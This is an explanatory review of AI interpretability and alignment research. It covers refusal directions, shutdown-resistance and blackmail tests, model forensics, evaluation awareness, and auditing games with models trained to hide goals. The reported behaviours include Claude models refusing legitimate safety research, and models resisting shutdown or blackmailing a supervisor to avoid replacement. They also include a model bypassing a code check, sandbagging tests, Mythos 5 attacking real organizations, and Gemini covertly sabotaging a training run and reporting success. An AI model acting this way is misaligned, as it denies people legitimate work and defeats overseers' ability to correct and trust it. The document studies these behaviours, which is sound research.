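This gave the researchers one direction for harm and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test couldn't show that the two had different functions. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their slides illustrate the results with two requests.

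| Request | Usual answer | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

The researchers added the harm direction for a request about a cake and subtracted it for a request about a bomb. In both cases, the model reversed its answer about whether the request was harmful. Adding the refusal direction didn't change its answer about the cake request, which the researchers took as a sign that the model still judged that request harmless.

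That last step is shaky, because models also use the word "No" to refuse. In the bomb example, the refusal direction produced "No" where it was the wrong answer, so it may have produced the "No" about the cake in the same way. A reader of the team's blog post, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words that express refusal. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels such as A and B would make a cleaner test. The basic distinction still holds, since the two directions have opposite effects on the answer about the cake.

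### Several directions that control refusal

Even if harm and refusal are separate, a single direction might control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization instead of averaging to look for other directions. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five directions that affected refusal and were at right angles to one another. Mixtures of the directions in a set generally affected refusal too.

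Removing one direction from a model can affect another, even if the two are at right angles. On the flat map, removing (0.6, 0.8) doesn't change a text's score on the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). But a real model passes its activations through many more layers, which can mix the two directions. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

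They therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing either direction must not change the other's strength at any layer. Several directions nearly met it and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. In a small Gemma model, removing more of them together had a larger effect, as one would expect if each contributes separately.

This is good evidence against a single direction, but weaker evidence for several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues used the original direction to generate the target responses for their optimization, so the new directions may be several ways of producing the same output. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimization can also find ways of controlling a model that play no part in its normal operation. They showed that changing the prompt could weaken one of the new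 directions, but they had optimized those prompts to do so, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these studies focused on harmful requests, but models decline for many other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests beyond the models' abilities, questions that treated them as people, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that the models refused by mistake.

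The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, their cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

Yet adding almost any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers built a test set in which each unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every one of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both kinds of request. The directions differed mostly in how they made the model refuse. One derived from questions that treated the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while one derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

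Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. However, when nearly every rate is close to 100%, differences between directions are hard to see. The researchers also tried weaker settings, where the directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually but followed the same overall pattern. At least one direction, the one for incomplete requests in Qwen, was an exception and left refusals at 50% of harmful and 47% of harmless requests, almost exactly where they had started.

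Removing directions had less uniform effects, which experiments that only added directions would have missed. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds mostly disappeared, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

The researchers broke the activations down into features to see what the categories share. A small core of features was active in refusals of all kinds, while many others appeared in only one or a few categories and often matched a particular subject or style. Different directions could have similar effects because they all include part of the core. The researchers don't assume this holds for much larger models.

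### Refusal in other languages

Comparing languages is another way to separate the mechanism that controls refusal from whatever triggers it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. A direction computed from English affected refusals in all of them, as did directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai.

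The unmodified models nevertheless refused much less in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 98% of harmful requests in English but only 17% in Yoruba. If the control works in every language, the problem probably arises before the control acts. The activations fit that explanation, because outside English they often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly, so the control received only a weak signal.

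*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested this further in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Ivanova measured the share of harmful requests the model refused before and after she added the English refusal direction.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 75% | 99% |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% |

In languages where the model rarely refused on its own, the English refusal direction could still produce many refusals, though it worked less well than in Belarusian.

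Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik, by contrast, had little reliable effect on refusals in any of the languages Ivanova tried, including their own. Removing the Bashkir direction even raised refusals of Bashkir requests, from 12% to 28%. This makes sense because the average difference between harmful and harmless requests can isolate refusal only if the model treats the two sets differently, and in these languages it barely did. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction aligned most closely with the English one in later layers, so measuring at the usual layer may have missed a real signal. Her study covers one model, and she checked the machine translations using her knowledge of related languages, so some errors may remain.

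### One control, several causes

These results fit together if we separate what triggers a refusal from what carries it out. Suppose a model refuses whenever a quantity $c$ is greater than 1, and

$$c = h + a + m$$

where $h$ rises when the model recognizes harm, $a$ when a request exceeds its abilities, and $m$ when information is missing. Adding 2 to $c$ makes the model refuse everything. Holding $c$ at zero prevents every refusal. By the usual definitions, $c$ is necessary and sufficient for refusal, yet three separate mechanisms can cause one, and neither intervention shows which of them was responsible for a particular refusal.

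Similarly, cutting the wire to a fire alarm's bell silences it, and sending a current through the wire rings it, but neither test shows whether smoke, heat or a person usually sets off the alarm.

Real models don't fit the equation exactly. Many refusals persisted after researchers removed the safety direction, so different kinds of refusal only partly share the same control. It can also be hard to test whether a feature is necessary when a model has backups. Joad and colleagues cite research on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. If a backup takes over, the original feature will look unnecessary even though it normally produces the behavior.

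*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) proposes that refusal also depends on the character the model is playing. None of these interventions shows which stage of training produced this control over refusal. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already often refuse, and that refusal directions taken from their instruction-tuned versions also work in them, which suggests that post-training strengthened something already present.

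### When Claude declined safety research

A refusal can also raise a question about the model's motive, and the answer depends a great deal on what triggered the refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models would sabotage research intended to make AI safer. In its simulations, a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, reported no sabotage by three Claude models. But Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently declined to help. They objected to the direction of the research, to involvement in their own training or to the scope of the proposed changes.

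The refusals looked like self-interest. The full account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), reports that the models also often refused to help with research that reduces model autonomy, which a model would have reason to do if it wanted to protect itself or its successors.

The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research concerned the tested model or a different one. Souly and colleagues found that refusals generally depended on the purpose. That doesn't rule out self-interest, because the purposes included reducing self-preservation, which a self-interested model would presumably dislike. Making a different model the subject isn't a perfect control either, because, as the researchers point out, the tested model could still expect the other one to replace it.

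Models also refused some ordinary research, which counts against self-interest as the whole explanation. This happened partly because another AI model played the user and sometimes made harmless tasks sound worrying. For instance, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. Claude had no obvious self-interest in refusing that request, but it might understandably have looked improper.

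Anthropic reproduced the refusals and, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, suggested instead that the models were reacting to language common in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. People who write jailbreaks often justify a request before anyone has questioned it, or give needless detail about why it is legitimate. Honest researchers describing a project may do the same. Anthropic also found that rewording the requests often avoided the refusals.

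Anthropic's main example was a request to make safety tests more realistic, so that the model taking them couldn't tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, arguing that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. The researchers wondered whether this odd argument was a cover story. They found that the model's internal features for harmful and deceptive behavior were already active while it read the request, before it began to answer. They found no additional sign of concealment or false excuses where it gave its reasons.

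The order suggests that the model classed the request as harmful and then refused, much as Zhao and colleagues' distinction would predict. It also makes an invented excuse less likely. But the features don't show why the model saw harm. A model that objected to losing autonomy might also represent research on reducing autonomy as harmful. The features also don't show whether the user seemed suspicious or the project seemed objectionable, since either could make a request look harmful. The published analysis covers a single example, described as representative, from Opus 4.6, which was not one of the two models that had refused most often.

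A third possibility is that the models sincerely disapproved of some of the research and were neither protecting themselves nor suspecting a trick. AISI's retest, which Anthropic quotes in the system card, gives this some support. Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research in 62% of interactions and Opus 4.5 in 60%, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 seemed less suspicious of users and accepted their explanations more readily, yet it often said it disapproved of the research and then did the technical work anyway. It also refused tasks more often when they were for safety research than when the same tasks had a general research purpose. Suspicion of users may therefore explain many of the earlier models' refusals, while disapproval may explain some of the refusals that remained in Opus 4.6.

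The fall in refusals, like the fall in Claude's blackmail rate after training, is weak evidence about the cause. In Anthropic's own test, the refusal rate dropped from around 60% to 14%, but Anthropic had set out to reduce it. By 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported almost no refusals from Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It cautioned that the models could recognize its scenarios as tests when asked, and that this might have affected their behavior.

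The blog post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* includes this case in a list of alarming behaviors that "turned out to have benign explanations". But its entry on the case states only that the model "may be interpreting" the setting as a jailbreak attempt, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

A better test could give Opus 4.5 four versions of the same request, with or without the unprompted justification, and with the research applied either to Claude or to an unrelated model that would never replace it. If Claude suspects a jailbreak, removing the justification should reduce refusals even when the research affects Claude. If it is protecting itself, refusals should depend more on whose autonomy is at stake than on the justification. If it disapproves of the research, it should object to all four versions. The test would have to use the older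 models, because the newer ones hardly ever refuse such requests.

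## Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

Self-protection was only one of several possible motives when Claude declined safety research. It seems a more obvious motive when a model interferes with its own shutdown. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research and at Google DeepMind both tested this behavior and publicly disagreed about what it meant.

At least three motives could lead a model to resist shutdown. It could value its own survival, regardless of its task. It could be protecting a task that it can't finish once it is off. Or it could be trying to do what the user wants, but misjudging which of two conflicting instructions matters more.

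### Math problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behavior, gave each model a series of simple math problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down its computer. The model could allow this and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and keep working. In the first tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs.

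*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) expanded this to more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) summarizes the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reporting that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding a line to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that it should allow the shutdown even at the expense of the task, and to 2% only when the message put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

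Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model. These figures fit that conclusion, but they come from trials where the instruction not to interfere with shutdown was in the user's message. When Schlatter and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt instead, models were consistently less likely to obey it. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite being explicitly told not to.

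In Palisade's tests, models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved from the user's message to the system prompt. This was surprising, because OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions, which go in the system prompt, above a user's. When the instruction was in the user's message, models often said they had ignored it because the developer's instructions came first. If that were the reason, moving it to the system prompt should have reduced resistance, so the explanation was probably a rationalization.

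### DeepMind's reply

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. When Gemini didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. In a third of these episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. The researchers suspected that the instructions were unclear, so they changed them to test this.

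The researchers counted a response as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. By this strict standard, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes without an instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user's message told it to allow shutdown. Many of the failures were mild, such as trying to submit answers early. When the researchers then made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should keep asking for problems, compliance rose to 100%.

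The researchers ran two more versions of the experiment to test for a survival drive. In one, they kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In the other, they went back to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after Gemini had submitted its answers, so it had no task left to protect. Gemini complied every time in both versions, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 episodes of each.

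The table compares these results with what each motive predicts.

| Motive | Shutdown after the task | Shutdown clearly takes priority | Model will also be wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, strongly enough to override instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists more |
| Finishing the task | Complies | Complies if obedience matters more | No change |
| Doing what the user wants, but unsure what that is | Complies | Complies | No change |
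| *Observed* | *Complied* | *Complied* | *Complied* |

These results are strong evidence against the first motive in this test. If Gemini resisted shutdown even 0.3% of the time, 1,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. But a preference for survival weak enough for any clear instruction to outweigh it would also lead to full compliance, and DeepMind's team accepted that its results did not rule this out. The experiments also can't distinguish between the other two motives, because both would lead to full compliance as long as the model cares more about obeying than about finishing its task.

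### Do clear instructions always work?

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and published the results while DeepMind's team was still writing. It reported that codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model, resisted shutdown in 47% of tests even when the prompt told it to allow shutdown with the task incomplete. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's wordings in their own test and found them less effective than their own instructions, possibly because their own also told the model what complying involved.

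A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, compared the two approaches in Palisade's original setup, using Palisade's measure. With Palisade's instruction, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. With instructions modeled on DeepMind's, it never resisted. So DeepMind's result doesn't depend on its stricter measure or its rebuilt test. But neither DeepMind nor this participant tested Grok 4, the model that had been most resistant to explicit instructions.

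The two teams also got different results when they threatened the model's existence. Palisade found that every model it tested resisted shutdown substantially more when told in the prompt that it would never run again. DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no effect, perhaps because the team's instructions had already made clear what the model should do.

A commenter on Palisade's post found something similar. The commenter suspected that models act as if a hidden grader were scoring them, as in reinforcement learning, so the rewritten prompt said that models would earn points for the math, but that after a shutdown notice they could earn points only by shutting down. Models resisted in at most 1 of 100 runs, and in at most 2 of 100 when the prompt added that they would never run again. A threat to a model's existence may therefore have an effect only when the instructions don't make clear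 that the model should shut down. Even that effect needn't reflect a wish to survive, since Palisade thought the models had probably recognized its threat as fictional.

### What counts as self-preservation?

Some critics of DeepMind's reply accepted its results but thought it didn't address their concern about instrumental convergence, the idea that certain steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. A model that reasons "I can't finish if I'm off, so I should prevent the shutdown" is already doing what they fear, even without a survival drive. If an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning, the reasoning may still be present.

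A member of DeepMind's team replied that the source of the goal matters. A model that gets its goal from the prompt is a powerful and dangerous tool, but developers can give it limits that take priority over that goal. A model that carries its own goal from one conversation to the next is dangerous in itself, and instructions may not restrain it. The critic answered that the risk is much the same if a model concludes in each conversation that staying on would help it achieve its goal.

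This part of the dispute is about which behavior should be called shutdown resistance and cause concern, so counting more shutdowns wouldn't resolve it. Thorstad adds that survival may help a model achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole. If the model also cares about respecting people's wishes, that goal can favor accepting shutdown. The DeepMind results fit this, since the models gave up the math task once the instructions were clear.

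Still, researchers can test part of the disagreement. DeepMind's team is reassured because plain instructions can set a model's priorities. One commenter predicted that a general instruction, such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", would not stop the resistance. A member of the team agreed, reasoning that a model in such an odd situation can't tell what the user intends. If they are right, developers would have to foresee each conflict and write an instruction for it, which would make the critics' worry more serious. Another useful test would be to give the model its goal through fine-tuning instead of the prompt, then see whether a clear instruction to allow shutdown still works.

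### Blackmail without a task to protect

In the best-known blackmail test, a model reads a company's fictional emails and learns that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancels the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues traced this behavior mainly to a gap in safety training, but this finding doesn't establish what a model is trying to achieve when it blackmails someone.

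The original study, published by Anthropic in 2025, included a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the supervisor. This is better evidence of self-preservation than Palisade's test, because trying to finish a task can't explain the blackmail. But while some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, others wrote that the replacement might not really have the same priorities, or that their shutdown must be bad for the company because they had been good for it. The researchers suspected a combination of causes.

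Hopman and colleagues later found that much of the blackmail depended on one sentence in the prompt, an instruction to analyze what the model's situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Removing the sentence cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The sentence may have suggested to the model that the scenario called for drastic action, or it may have drawn attention to a threat that the model already cared about. Researchers also need to explain the blackmail that remained without the sentence.

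Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the reasons that models write down affect what they do. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek R1. For each sentence, they had the model rewrite its reasoning from that point 100 times. Models often restate an idea after losing the sentence that contained it, so the researchers repeated the process until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They then compared the outcomes with and without it, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

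$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ without the idea and $Q_i$ the probability with it. The outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. For sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," the average difference was about 0.001 to 0.003. A value of 0.003 means no outcome became more or less likely by more than about four percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more influence. The self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts.

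Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes, and that this challenges self-preservation as an explanation. The first conclusion is well supported in these four models. The second goes beyond what the experiment shows, because the shutdown threat stayed in the prompt throughout and could have influenced the model without being mentioned. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers show that a hint at a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question gradually biased a model's reasoning even when the model never referred to the hint. A wish to survive could work the same way. A more direct test would remove the shutdown threat from the emails and leave the affair in.

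### How model forensics works

Model forensics applies this kind of investigation to any worrying action. *Model Incrimination* (2026) presents a procedure and tests it in six simulated settings. Investigators first read the model's transcripts, including its chain of thought, to collect possible motives. They then change one feature of the prompt or environment at a time to see which affect the behavior. As their hypotheses become more precise, they predict what the model will do in new situations and check whether the predictions hold.

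The researchers distinguish misalignment, in which a model knowingly acts against the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realizing it. Since nobody can directly observe a model's true motive, they rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

In one case, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to a software project and then save its work. The check blocked the save because the project already contained many errors. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

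That remark suggested laziness, meaning here a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. A lazy model should take fewer shortcuts when there is less to fix, and the workaround rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results make a good case for laziness, though either alone would be weak evidence, since a model might reasonably decide that a few errors are part of the job and hundreds are not.

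It was harder to determine whether Kimi knew that the user would object. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it had something to hide, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it didn't. They treat this as only weak evidence that Kimi didn't know. It might have suspected a test, failed to see that a narrow review would help it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it.

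### The claim about o3

Some of the same researchers went too far in another case, which concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. o3 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading a document that said developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% on the test, and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1's reasoning suggested that it often took this as an instruction to score low.

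To test that explanation, the researchers wrote two new versions of the materials, neither of which told the models to do their best. In one, they removed a mention of deployment from the prompt, made the document longer and labeled the passage about consequences as meant only for developers. In the other, they presented the passage as text developers had removed to keep the model from seeing it. Both models stopped sandbagging in both versions. The researchers wrote that unclear instructions fully explained the sandbagging.

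A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. That study varied the consequence of a high score. o3 didn't sandbag significantly when a high score led to an updated spreadsheet or lost points, but it did when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities. If o3 had simply mistaken the document for an instruction, it should have sandbagged in the spreadsheet case too.

The forensics team replied that the usual prompt also mentioned deployment, which could have caused confusion in exactly those cases. The critic then presented results from prompts that didn't mention deployment. Many of these prompts still led to sandbagging, but only when the consequences affected the model's future. The team agreed that this answered its objection and withdrew its claim that confusion fully explained o3's behavior, though it remained confident about R1.

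The critic also argued that investigators can nearly always find some set of changes that makes a behavior go away. The team replied, fairly, that it had designed its changes for R1 and then tried them once on o3, so it hadn't searched until something worked. But the changes could still have worked on o3 for a reason other than clearing up confusion. The clearer instructions in the shutdown tests could also have worked for another reason. Those tests show that a model will stop when told to, but they don't show that confusion made it resist.

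### When a changed prompt misleads

It is hard to change one feature and leave everything else the same, and a change can be incomplete. Palisade replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" to test whether resistance depended on a threat to the model itself. This lowered resistance in o3 but not in the other models. However, a model could easily work out that it was running on the machine, so the new wording may not have removed the threat.

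A change meant to test one explanation can also have side effects. The forensics team conceded that o3 might have read the label "Models ignore, for devs only" as an instruction not to sandbag. DeepMind's clearer prompt changed both the model's priorities and its understanding of how to comply, so the improvement can't be credited to priorities alone. Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning can cause a similar problem. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten objections to blackmail had little effect, while objections the model itself produced at that point could sometimes eliminate the blackmail. If they had tested only the handwritten objections, they would have underestimated how much such thoughts matter.

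Causes can also interact. When any one of several reasons is enough to make a model act, removing them one at a time can make each look irrelevant. In a related investigation, Kimi K2.5 was improving a company's pitch to investors when it found that the company's technology was helping to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it disclosed the problem or otherwise raised the alarm. Removing the ethically troubling material lowered this to 35%, and also removing several other concerns lowered it to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed several stronger reasons.

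### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can distort all these experiments, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Such awareness is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models don't always mention these suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

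Models that suspect they are being tested sometimes behave better and sometimes worse. In Anthropic's original blackmail study, models blackmailed more often when they wrote that the situation was real. Gemini has shown the opposite pattern in some tests, recognizing which bad action a test was looking for and then taking it on purpose. It reasoned similarly in the shutdown test, often treating the notice as a puzzle. So researchers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse, or always better, outside tests.

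Researchers rarely measure how a model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behavior. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't isn't enough, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary how realistic a scenario seems while keeping the temptation in it the same.

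A model's belief that it is in a simulation can't simply excuse what it does, as one incident shows. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

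In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in simulation. The model again often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So the model may have written that it was in a test without acting for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

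### Will the next case be benign too?

The forensics researchers' list of benign explanations has ten entries, including Claude's refusals of safety research, the shutdown resistance and the blackmail. The researchers compiled it to show that bad behavior doesn't prove bad intent, so it isn't a random sample of cases. It therefore doesn't establish that the next case will probably have a benign explanation too. Some entries are also benign only in a narrow sense. In one, a version of Claude was so strongly inclined to finish a user's task that it took risks the user wouldn't have accepted.

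The value of a record of benign findings depends on how often investigators would clear a model that had acted with bad intent. Suppose that under one theory every alarming case is benign, and under another, one in five involves bad intent. If investigators always recognize the bad cases, ten benign findings in a row favor the first theory by about 9 to 1, because the chance of ten in a row under the second is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. But if investigators wrongly clear 60% of the bad cases, each finding has a 92% chance of being benign under the second theory, and ten in a row favor the first by only about 2 to 1. Both ratios assume that the cases are independent, although many involve similar models, methods and investigators.

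The error rate may also rise as models improve, because a capable model with bad intentions would have good reason to act where its behavior could plausibly be blamed on confusion. The existing record comes largely from tests with odd or conflicting instructions, so it supports expecting confusion in similar tests but is weaker evidence about a model that understands its instructions and hides what it does.

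*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the second kind. In a simulated AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's capacity for introspection. After the project leader overruled it, Gemini wrote that it should "intervene subtly", secretly made the training run ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when questioned directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models tested never interfered covertly.

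Confusion about the instructions is a poor explanation for this, and so is a wish to survive, since the run didn't threaten Gemini's own operation. But in 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also said that it might be in a test, which it did far more often than most of the other models. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether suspecting a test made the sabotage more likely.

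## How do researchers test the methods that decide between explanations?

To test a method, researchers need a model whose odd behavior has a known cause. Most of the habits in earlier sections don't have one. Nobody can look up why Gemini sabotaged that training run, for example, so nobody can check whether an investigator's answer is right. Researchers therefore usually create a test case by training a model to have a habit and hide it. Other people or models then try to discover the habit without being told what it is.

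### Auditing games

Anthropic ran such a game with human teams in March 2025. It had trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that goal. Three of the four teams found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but that researchers found features for it in the model's activations.

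Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer. In a later game about sandbagging, the models' inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each habit using either example conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which penalized confessions directly. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56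 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted habit. The table shows how often at least one guess did.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
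| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's answer. None of these methods helped until a second model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts. The success rates are also higher than they would be if the investigator had to commit to one guess.

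Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the habit came from documents and the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by almost four points when the training penalized confessions. With the hardest models, which had learned their habit from conversations and gone through the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

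A tool can turn up the right evidence and still not help if the investigator hardly uses it or gets distracted by it. In two thirds of runs where the investigator had text completion and had to write its own prompts, it never tried the tool. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

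The investigator also sometimes saw a clue but failed to work out what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that breaks activations into features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the tool itself, though they say this may become less true as investigators become more capable.

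These games mostly test whether someone can find a habit. With goblins and em dashes, everyone could see the habit, and the dispute was about where it came from. Researchers could also use the AuditBench models to test whether someone can identify a habit's source, because each habit exists in versions that learned it from conversations and versions that learned it from documents. An investigator who already knew the habit could try to tell how each version learned it.

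### Planted causes may be too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a habit by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of texts, and this leaves marks that ordinary training may not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with the versions they started from. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

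$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ stands for a model's activations at token $j$. The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages were unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model responded to a neutral request with text about a cake-baking method.

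They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5. Using at most five exchanges with the models, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges. On the details of the fine-tuning, the first investigator earned a high grade for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

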